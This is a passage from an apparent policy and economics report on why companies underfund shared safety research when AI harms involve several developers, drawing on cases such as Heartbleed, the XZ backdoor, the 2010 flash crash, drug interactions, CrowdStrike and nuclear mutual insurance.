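$100,000 a year is trivial for companies of that size. The foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, told eWeek that every company he called wanted to help. This looks more like the case of Kunreuther and Heal's airlines than a determined refusal to pay, since the companies contributed once somebody asked them all together. But the request came only after a disaster, and companies may not respond the same way to a risk that has not yet caused one.

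The grant was temporary. According to OpenSSL (2023), sponsorship was too small and unstable to pay for staff, so since 2020 the project has relied mainly on support contracts. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight people to work on OpenSSL full-time. Because only paying customers receive support, the project has avoided much of its free-rider problem, and everyone benefits from the software that the same staff maintain.

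#### Whether the later funding was enough

The money raised after Heartbleed did not protect every important project. Developers had built Log4j, a free tool that programs use to record their own activity, into thousands of other software packages. In 2013 Log4j's volunteer team accepted a feature containing a serious flaw, later called Log4Shell, which an engineer at Alibaba reported in November 2021.

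The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US investigation, concluded that a focused review by a suitable expert could have found the flaw in 2013. The volunteers who developed Log4j didn't have the resources for such a review. They said that automated tests would have missed the flaw, though an extensive audit might have found it.

One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw in Log4j, or roughly 16 years of work for one person. That work fell on a user of Log4j rather than on the people who wrote it. Many other organisations first had to find out where they used Log4j, because nobody kept a list of its users. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in 2022, it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and attackers had exploited it less than many experts expected.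 The Board still called for sustained financial support for open-source security.

Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately sabotaged XZ Utils, a widely used tool for compressing files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin worked too slowly. Collin reminded them that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project", but gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. Another developer, Andres Freund, discovered it about five weeks later, before it had done much damage.

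The attacker caused this harm, but Collin's lack of help made the attack easier. *Lessons from XZ Utils*, which Cable and Black wrote for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that companies profiting from open-source software should contribute money or developers' time. Paying a second maintainer might have relieved the pressure on Collin, but it wouldn't have ruled out the attack, since a patient attacker could apply for a paid position too.

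AI companies now help fund this work. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three others gave a total of $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). That is more than twice the 2014 sum, but AI has also given maintainers more to do. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create review work for projects that often lack reliable funding. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

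These cases are good evidence that rich companies can neglect something they all depend on. They are weak evidence for liability diffusion, because the companies shared a benefit rather than the blame for a harm. Heartbleed was clearly a flaw in OpenSSL, whose developers gave the code away and, as is normal for open-source software, disclaimed liability for it. Most of the neglected work was also care, such as code review, rather than research.

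### Automated trading and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That September, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a reconstruction of the events, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

An investment firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the share index. The program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, the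 program would sell 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even though the market had no more genuine buyers.

Orders from many firms contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) counted 15,422 accounts that traded these futures that day, of which 16 belonged to the high-frequency group. One trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, but economists disagree about how much this contributed to the crash. Most of the other trading programs seem to have done what their owners designed them to do.

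The losses fell on people whose orders went through at the wrong moment. Exchanges and regulators agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Trades with smaller price differences stood, so someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price got nothing back.

Each trading firm had reason to prevent failures of its own programs. In 2012, for example, a faulty program cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. But no firm could study how everyone's orders interacted, because each saw mainly its own records and the public price data. Even regulators needed nearly five months to explain the 2010 flash crash. The SEC therefore ordered exchanges and brokers in 2012 to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order in US shares and options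 from start to finish.

Firms were slow to build and pay for the system. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, and the exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay its costs of well over $100 million a year. The SEC approved a formula for dividing the costs in 2023, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2025. A law that required AI companies to keep joint logs could lead to the same dispute unless it also specified who pays.

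Limits on trading came much sooner. By June 2010 the SEC had approved a trial of five-minute pauses for any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, more than three months before the report on the causes. A pause works without anyone knowing who is to blame, although Delaney and colleagues expected unclear responsibility to make effective rules hard to write. But on 24 August 2015, a later version of the system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made some funds harder to price.

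The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the futures market, already had an automatic safeguard before the crash. It stopped trading for five seconds during the fall, and prices then began to recover. The exchange earned fees from everyone who traded there, so it had a commercial reason to keep the market orderly. An online marketplace for AI agents could have the same incentive, but agents that meet on the open internet have no such operator to protect them.

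The flash crash is the closest of these cases to a multi-developer harm in which each agent works as designed. It supports the claim that firms may not produce knowledge about a system when each sees only part of it. It is weaker evidence about liability, because firms didn't have the data to study the whole market, and there is no sign that they would have studied it if courts had been better at dividing the damages.

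### Drugs that are dangerous together

Drug makers face a similar problem, because two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, the liver normally turns the allergy drug terfenadine, sold in the United States as Seldane, into a harmless substance before much of it reaches the heart. Ketoconazole, an antifungal from a different company, blocks the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm.

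Patients bore the harm. Either company could have tested the combination, but much of the important early evidence came from elsewhere. In 1990, five years after Seldane went on sale, doctors described a patient who had taken both drugs. In 1993 Honig and colleagues, at the US military's medical school, showed in six healthy volunteers that ketoconazole raised terfenadine levels and affected the heart. The maker withdrew Seldane from the American market in 1998, after introducing a safer replacement.

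The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now expects companies to check whether a drug interacts with other drugs before it approves the drug. In the laboratory, a company finds out which enzymes break its drug down and whether the drug blocks or stimulates any of them. If the results suggest a risk, the company usually gives volunteers its drug together with a standard drug known to depend on the same enzyme or to block it. The drug's label then warns doctors about dangerous combinations, including those with other companies' products.

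This works because companies don't have to test every pair. A thousand drugs can form 499,500 pairs, but a company can test a new drug against a short list of enzymes and predict how it will interact with hundreds of other drugs. The rule also makes clear that the company seeking approval must do the studies and pay for them, even if the older drug in a dangerous pair belongs to a rival.

The scheme has gaps. A company can test only for mechanisms that scientists already understand, and patients may take five or more drugs at once. Sellers of herbal remedies don't need FDA approval, and no company has a duty to study how these products interact with drugs, so the US National Institutes of Health uses public money to fund a centre that does.

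A company is not always protected from liability when another company's product contributes to a harm. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 after reports of fatal muscle damage. Of 31 deaths reported in the United States, 12 involved patients who were also taking gemfibrozil, another company's drug. Bayer later paid more than $1 billion to settle claims over cerivastatin, without admitting liability. Many of those claims did not involve gemfibrozil, but Bayer could not assume that the other drug's role would protect it.

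The drug rules are the best evidence that underinvestment is not inevitable when harms involve several companies. A regulator could similarly require a developer to test each new AI agent against a standard set of other companies' agents. Drugs are easier to test, however, because a molecule stays the same for decades, while an AI company may replace its model within months. Researchers also know which enzymes matter for drug interactions. Nobody has yet found a comparably short list of mechanisms that predicts how AI agents will fail together, and looking for one would count as safety research rather than care.

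### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers using Windows. It crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike found that its software had tried to read 21 values when only 20 were available. Because the software ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

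There was little doubt that CrowdStrike had caused the outage, and it was the company best placed to prevent it. The necessary precaution was also well known. A supplier can send an update to a small group of computers first and continue only if they keep working. CrowdStrike did not do this for this type of update, although it was profitable and charged for its product.

Companies other than CrowdStrike bore most of the cost. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines estimated its own losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability to Delta in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2 per cent of that amount. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case continue, including a gross negligence claim that might allow Delta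 to recover more than the cap.

Within weeks, CrowdStrike had nevertheless introduced staged releases, given customers more control over updates and hired outside firms to review its code. It paid for this work itself and offered customers concessions to keep their business. When everyone knows whose product failed, concern for reputation can prompt a fast response even if liability is small, but here it evidently didn't prompt enough care before the failure.

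This outage shows that a supplier can neglect a cheap precaution even when liability is not spread across several parties. Although Windows was involved, the outage was not a multi-developer harm in the sense relevant to step 2. The contract did not bind strangers, such as passengers stuck at an airport, but the law often makes it hard for them to recover purely financial losses.

### Separating the causes

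The cases suggest different reasons for the low spending before each harm. The table gives a judgement of how much each reason mattered.

| Case | Shared responsibility for the harm | Free distribution | Limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Small | Large | Large |
| Flash crash | Large, together with missing data | Small | Unclear |
| Drug interactions before systematic testing | Moderate | None | Small |
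| CrowdStrike | Small | None | Large |

We can check these judgements by imagining that a single cause were removed. If all of OpenSSL's users had had to pay a small fee, the project could have hired reviewers without any change in the law. If CrowdStrike had owed its customers their full losses, a staged release would clearly have been worth the cost. But charging for software would not have helped anyone foresee the flash crash, since the trading firms were already making money, and unlimited liability would not have let any of them see the whole market.

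The leading AI companies charge for access to their best models, so OpenSSL's lack of funding is a poor guide to what they can afford. OpenSSL is more relevant to the software that connects their agents. In 2025, Google gave the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies communicate. Anthropic later gave its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, to a new fund at the foundation. Both protocols are free to use. A flaw in either could affect many companies' agents at once, and companies could neglect the protocols for the same reasons they neglected OpenSSL, even if courts could easily identify the source of the harm.

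## Whether AI companies could fund the research together

After Heartbleed, large software companies agreed within two months to share the cost of maintaining OpenSSL. AI companies might do the same for safety research. In the earlier example, a $30 million project would halve the $150 million of harm that three firms' purchasing agents cause. The firms share the liability equally, so each would save $25 million. None would fund the project alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and come out $15 million ahead.

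### Why a firm might hold out

A firm may refuse to pay because the other two can also afford the project. If one refuses, the others can contribute $15 million each and still gain $10 million each, while the firm that refused gains the full $25 million. The three could sign a pledge that nobody pays unless everyone does. But a firm may still refuse if it suspects that the other two would go ahead without it rather than give up $10 million each.

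A more expensive project can be easier to fund. A $60 million project would cost three firms $20 million each and leave each $5 million ahead, but two firms would lose money by funding it alone. A firm that refused to contribute would therefore end the project, so it could not free-ride on the others.

Free riding becomes easier as the number of firms grows. If ten equal firms shared the liability, the $30 million project would save each of them $7.5 million. Five firms could fund it at $6 million each and still gain, so the other five could benefit without paying.

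Firms have more reason to fund research together when they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a similar project comes up every year. A firm that refuses to pay gains an extra $10 million that year, but if the others then end the arrangement, it loses $15 million in every later year. Refusing makes sense only for a firm that cares little about later years, perhaps because it expects to win the race to AGI or go bankrupt before then.

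The firms that pay could also keep the findings from those that don't. This works if courts can trace each harm, because a firm that stays out then saves nothing and would gain $15 million by joining. It fails if courts split the liability equally. When the other two firms use the findings, the total harm falls by $50 million, and the firm that stays out saves a third of that, about $16.7 million, which is more than it would gain by joining. Liability diffusion therefore makes joint funding harder too.

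### How American nuclear operators came to police one another

The owners of American nuclear reactors have to pay for one another's accidents, and they also run a joint safety institute. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to limit the industry's liability, requires the payments. Under the current rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. In total, about $16.3 billion is available, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

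Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. Insurance covers the first $500 million, and the owners split the other $4.5 billion equally among all their reactors, including the damaged one, at about $47 million per reactor. The owner at fault therefore pays only about one cent of each extra dollar of damage. Like liability diffusion, the rule weakens each owner's incentive to protect the public from its own reactor, but it also gives every owner a reason to worry about other owners' reactors.

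For several years, that reason had little visible effect. Trout notes that Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but the owners created no effective joint safety body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Even that accident did not trigger the payments. It cost insurers about $71 million, and $140 million of ordinary cover was available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that the accident made owners realise belatedly that they were insuring one another. The timing fits that explanation, but owners may equally well have acted because they feared a public backlash and tougher regulation.

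Nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, and each operator contributed according to the number of reactors it owned.

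INPO gives each site a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president reads the grades aloud at a private meeting of all the operators' chief executives. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to this private criticism and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to federal authority or penalties.

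That explanation probably understates the role of insurance and the regulator. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage at each site, and only one company sells it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which its customers own. The insurer requires customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and charges less for sites with good grades. INPO membership is nominally voluntary, but an operator would find it very hard to leave.

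Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how the regulator helped. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to shut, and a panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had needed time to gain this influence. Some members challenged it during its first five years, after which the industry gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a think tank.

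The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly after 1979, but regulation also became stricter, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can judge it impartially.

#### Why AI companies would find this harder

In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers. The oil spill commission saw similar obstacles to cooperation in offshore drilling, where companies use varied, fast-changing technology and want to keep it secret.

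INPO also mainly inspects plants and spreads good practice, which is care rather than safety research. Oil companies offer a less encouraging example of joint research. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, they promised substantial funding for research into cleaning up oil spills, partly through a joint non-profit company. The oil spill commission found that these commitments "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed". After the 2010 spill, four companies committed $1 billion to equipment to contain another spill, but the commission could not tell how much, if anything, they would spend on further research.

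New companies may not want to join an industry programme. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully, while Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Most companies considering new American reactors have never built one, and an industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers have yet to see any benefit from membership. Start-ups and foreign developers could be similarly reluctant to join a research fund set up by the leading AI companies.

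### Making AI companies pay for one another's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like the nuclear owners' shared payments for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Suppose one of five such companies causes a $100 billion disaster but can pay only $20 billion. The scheme would apply to the remaining $80 billion.

1. A court finds the company liable under ordinary law.
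2. The company pays what it can, which is $20 billion.
3. The other four pay the remaining $80 billion in proportion to how risky each one is. A formula estimates this from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.
4. Because each company could face such a bill, it monitors the others and helps them become safer.

Suppose the formula assigns the four other companies 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the excess. A $30 million research project would reduce the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand, and so the expected harm by $100 million. Under present law, the company at risk of causing the disaster would save only $20 million in expected liability, and its rivals would save nothing, so nobody would fund the project. Under the proposal, the company with the 40 per cent share would save $32 million and could fund the project alone. Alternatively, all five could gain by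 paying $6 million each. For this reason, Friedman expects the companies to develop and share tools for controlling AI systems.

One objection is that careless companies would shift their costs to careful ones. Friedman's main answer is that a company would have to use up its own money before its rivals paid anything. It would have no more reason to be careless than it has now, because today its victims bear whatever it cannot pay. That answer is convincing but incomplete, because careful companies still need a way to influence careless ones. They cannot inspect a rival's unreleased models without its consent, and a small, reckless developer may not care what they think of it.

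The formula is another weakness because computing power and revenue mainly measure a company's size. A company that doubled its safety spending would still owe the same share if its size did not change, so the formula would have to include safety practices to reward that spending.

The scheme also would not necessarily slow a race. Shared liability spreads more of the loss across the whole industry, and a loss that hits every company equally does not reduce the advantage of winning, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

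Companies that pay for one another's disasters also have a shared interest in hiding warning signs. According to Trout, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and they abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear owners.

Finally, the scheme starts only after a court has found someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It would help with disasters too large for one company to pay for, but not with a harm that nobody can trace.

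### Compulsory insurance through a single insurer

Trout proposes that governments require the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as an AI agent disabling critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. Developers could not insure through their own subsidiaries, because that would do little to correct their incentives.

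Trout expects ordinary insurers not to sell much more than $500 million of such cover. The developers would therefore have to set up a mutual, as nuclear plant owners did. If they could not agree on one, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover through a joint body. A mutual would be cheaper for the developers because it returns any surplus to them. Either way, one insurer would probably cover the whole industry.

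A single insurer covering all the developers would have a much stronger incentive to fund research than several competing ones. Suppose a $30 million project would cut each of five developers' chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand, and each developer has $10 billion of cover. Five separate insurers would each save $10 million in expected claims, so none would fund the project alone. A single insurer would save $50 million and fund it. The developers could not free ride, because they would all pay for the research through their compulsory premiums.

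The single insurer's decision depends heavily on the amount of cover. With policies of $2 billion, it would save only $10 million and would turn down a project that would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Trout's suggested minimum would therefore leave much worthwhile research unfunded unless the insurer also considered harm beyond the claims it pays.

Trout doesn't expect an insurer to fund research into speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer might even avoid research that would lead courts to demand more care, because more of its customers could then lose lawsuits.

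#### Whether insurers could price the risk

Insurers normally set premiums using records of past losses, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurance suggests that insurers may still be able to estimate the risk. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. An official report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later evidence favoured the insurers' estimate. But insurers have done badly with risks they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the effects of pandemic lockdowns on businesses. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could price risk crudely by a company's size and refuse cover to companies that lacked basic protections.

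A more serious problem is that several developers could suffer losses at the same time. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that when a few developers supply many applications, the failure of one model can affect them all. A flaw shared by several developers' models would be worse for a mutual. Suppose each of five developers has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of making a $2 billion claim. If the risks are independent, the mutual will face two or more claims in about one year in a thousand. If one shared flaw causes all the claims, the mutual will face $10 billion of claims in one year in a hundred, when its members are least able to put in more money.

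The shared flaws that would strain such an insurer are also a good subject for its research, since one discovery could protect all its customers. But the insurance requirement would cover only catastrophes, so the insurer would have no reason to study lesser harms, such as misread coffee orders or gradual price increases.

### What AI companies have paid for so far

AI companies have begun to pool money without any law requiring it. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have also agreed to share safety information with each other.

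Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of just over $10 million, which began in October 2023 and supports independent researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists contributed to it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects that received a little over $5 million in total. Two deal directly with interacting agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of agents, and the University of Toronto is studying how agents punish one another for breaking rules. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

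In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call covers four subjects:

- simulated markets and other places to test agents
- how groups of agents behave and fail
- the security of systems for identity, reputation and commitments between agents
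- ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do together

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to name the winners in the autumn.

This is the research that companies neglect according to step 4 of the argument, and researchers anywhere could use much of it. But Google is the only leading AI developer among the named funders, so the call is weak evidence that rival developers will fund such research together. It is good evidence that one company will help pay for it when governments and philanthropists share the cost.

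The Forum's fund is better evidence of cooperation between rivals, but the sums are small. Even if the four companies had contributed the first $10 million without philanthropists, each would have paid only $2.5 million in total. The 26 nuclear operators paid INPO an average of almost $4 million each in 2010 alone, though mostly for inspections. OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million to a research programme led by the British government, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

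These contributions show that AI companies will sometimes pay together for research their rivals can use, but not that they pay enough. The Forum received more than 100 proposals for its 11 grants, which suggests that some worthwhile projects went unfunded, although nobody outside the selection process knows how good the rejected proposals were. These figures also leave out the companies' own safety research. The joint funds may be small because free riding limits cooperation, or because companies think they can spend the money better themselves.

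### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that breaks it may have to pay three times the harm it caused. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from working together on safety, even if they would probably win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. The same year, the authorities withdrew guidelines that had recognised the benefits of some collaborations between competitors.

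Felstead considers cooperation ranging from sharing computing power for safety work to agreeing to pause development if a safety threshold is breached. A pause and a research project raise different legal questions. An agreement to sell less or release products later limits what customers can buy, and American courts often condemn such agreements without considering their benefits. For joint research, a 1984 federal law requires courts to weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. If the companies notify the authorities of the project and it is later found to have illegally harmed customers, they generally have to pay only for the actual harm plus legal costs, rather than three times the harm.

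Joint research can still be a cover for collusion. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the four leading American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing the devices. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly agree not to adopt an expensive safeguard until their joint research was complete. This risk is a good reason not to exempt everything that companies call safety work from antitrust law. Felstead suggests that Congress could instead model new legislation on existing rules for joint research and information sharing, or that regulators could issue guidance.

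The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. They don't need to discuss prices or release dates to pay outside researchers to study how agents interact. Testing one another's unreleased models is riskier, because each company may learn what its rivals plan to sell. The risk is greatest if the research reveals a danger and the companies agree to hold back their products until they have fixed it. Antitrust law may discourage companies from acting together on what they learn, but it hardly explains why they have put so little money into a fund for independent researchers.

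## The case for public funding

AI companies can jointly fund independent researchers, but so far they have done so only on a small scale. A government could fund the research through taxes, which firms cannot refuse to pay. That would prevent firms from holding out, but the government would still have to decide which research to fund and how much to spend.

### How much research to fund

A baker should bake another loaf if one customer will pay what it costs. But everybody can use the same lighthouse or research finding, so the usual rule is that a government should add up what one more unit is worth to each person and buy it if the total is more than the cost. This rule comes from a 1954 article by the economist Paul Samuelson, who usually gets the credit for introducing the theory of public goods to modern economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.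 Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had reached the same rule earlier, according to Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*.

Suppose the $30 million project on purchasing agents consists of three stages of $10 million each, and researchers could add a fourth. The three firms split the liability equally.

| Stage | Cost | Harm it prevents | Saving for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 28 | 9.3 |
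| 2 | 10 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

No firm would pay for even the first stage on its own. The government should fund only the first three stages, which together prevent the $75 million of harm in the original example.

The law affects who benefits from the project but not the total benefit. If victims always recover their losses, the three firms gain the full $75 million, or $25 million each. If victims win half the time, the firms gain $37.5 million and the victims gain the other $37.5 million. If victims can never prove their claims, they gain the full $75 million. A government can therefore work out whether the research is worthwhile without predicting how courts will divide the blame.

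Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that the simple version of Samuelson's rule holds only if taxes don't distort people's choices. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so the rule needs adjusting. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, a $10 million stage costs $12.5 million. The first three stages are still worth funding, but a stage that prevented $11 million of harm would not be.

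The right amount to spend on a public good can also depend on how income is distributed. In an example from Bergstrom, Claude and Dorothy share a fixed budget, and Claude cares more about the public good. If the budget is $100, they should spend $60 on the public good when they divide the rest equally, about $67 when Claude gets all the rest, and $50 when Dorothy does. Rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid the same injury from AI, so a government that added up those amounts would give too little weight to research that mainly protects the poor.

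### Which research qualifies

The rule justifies public money only for research that would not happen otherwise. If one firm bore half of the liability, the $30 million project would save it $37.5 million, so the firm might well fund it. If it did, a government grant would prevent no additional harm. The grant would only move the $30 million bill from the firm to taxpayers, and taxation would waste another $7.5 million.

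Officials can't be sure whether a firm would have funded the project itself. Public funding produces a net gain of $37.5 million if the firm would not have, and a net loss of $7.5 million if it would have. The grant is therefore worthwhile on average unless the chance that the firm would have paid is more than five in six. But this assumes that the agency can raise more money for other projects. If its budget is fixed, it also gives up whatever else the $30 million could have bought.

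The case for public funding applies to particular kinds of safety research, not all of it. Companies already have commercial reasons to study hallucination, and they have published plenty on interpretability without being paid to. They have much less reason to study price collusion that benefits their customers, or harms to which hundreds of companies each contribute a little. Shared tools for reporting incidents are also a good candidate for public funding, since Hammond and colleagues expect companies to undersupply them.

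### What public research has achieved

Most of the evidence concerns research in general. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated two effects of a firm's research on other firms. Others can learn from it, but competitors may lose customers to the firm's better products. Firms that patent in the same fields but sell to different customers should mainly learn from each other, while firms that sell similar products based on different technologies should mainly take each other's business. Bloom and colleagues used this difference, and changes in federal and state tax incentives for research, to estimate both effects for US firms. The learning effect was much larger, and society's return on the research was at least twice the firm's.

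Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018). They estimated that an additional dollar of research returned 57.7 per cent to society and 13.6 per cent to the firm, so the firm received a little less than a quarter of the value. Some of the apparent learning between firms may have other causes. When they used tax credits to isolate the effect of other firms' research on a firm's market value, their estimate fell by two-thirds, although the effect on productivity hardly changed.

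Both studies cover research that firms did themselves. They are good evidence that firms do too little of it, but they don't show that governments would do better.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied government research funding. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists score grant applications, and each institute funds the best-scoring ones until its budget runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cut-off than others, and so receive more funding. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that received this extra money with areas that didn't.

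An additional $10 million in public grants for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or one for every two or three grants. This net figure already accounts for private research that the public money may have displaced. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so an official who judged each grant by its stated purpose would have missed them.

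Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy. They examined every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA and the NIH, and identified those that other economic events probably hadn't caused. After an increase in non-defence research, business productivity rose slowly, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. The estimated return was 140 to 210 per cent, which means that each extra dollar of accumulated research added roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year.

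Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of a similar gain from defence research within 15 years, though their estimates for it were imprecise. One possible reason is that military research is often secret, so others can't build on it. Defence money also goes more to developing products than to basic research.

#### What these studies leave out

None of this work measures the returns to safety research. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review, found that most studies rely on wages, company growth and patent counts, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure wider social effects. Those measures are poorly suited to safety research. If a public project found that certain pricing agents collude, and retailers stopped using them, shoppers would save money, but the retailers' profits would fall and nobody would obtain a patent. Nobody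 can tell from the existing figures whether the returns to safety research are higher or lower than those to medical research.

Companies may also make less use of public safety findings than of public drug research. A drug company will use a public discovery that leads to a profitable medicine, but an AI company may ignore a safety finding if using it costs money. In the example, each firm could halve its agents' errors for free. Suppose this instead costs each firm $12 million a year. Halving one firm's errors would prevent $25 million of harm, but under equal liability that firm would save only $8.3 million, so it would not use the finding. The government would have spent $30 million on research that prevented no harm. If courts could trace each error, the firm would save the full $25 million and use the research.

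Public funding therefore works best alongside rules that make firms take care. It can produce knowledge that liability doesn't lead firms to fund, but firms still need a reason to apply it.

### Objections to public funding

#### Public money may replace private money

In the earlier example of a shared payment system, firm A would buy three units of protection at $1 million each and firm B would buy none, although four units would be best for the two firms combined. If a government provided one unit, A would buy only two, and the total would still be three. To reach four units by providing them directly, the government would have to pay for all four.

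A matching grant would cost the government $1 million instead of $4 million. If the government paid a quarter of the price of every unit, the fourth unit would cost A $0.75 million and save it $0.8 million, so A would buy all four. But it would be difficult to check that the firm spends the money on protection that others can use, and not on something it has relabelled as safety.

Public research doesn't usually seem to drive out private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private research spending rose after an increase in government funding, although the rise was small for non-defence research and temporary for defence research. But this is an average over a whole economy. There are only a few leading AI companies, and one of them could easily drop a project if it heard that a government was about to fund it.

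#### Firms should pay for the risks they create

If taxpayers fund the $30 million project, they pay to fix a problem that three companies' products cause. A levy of $10 million on each company would answer this objection and avoid raising general taxes. It would work like the joint funding described earlier, except that no company could opt out.

Where courts can't assign liability, the companies would save nothing and each would be $10 million worse off. The victims would gain $75 million, so the levy would still be worthwhile, but the companies would probably fight it.

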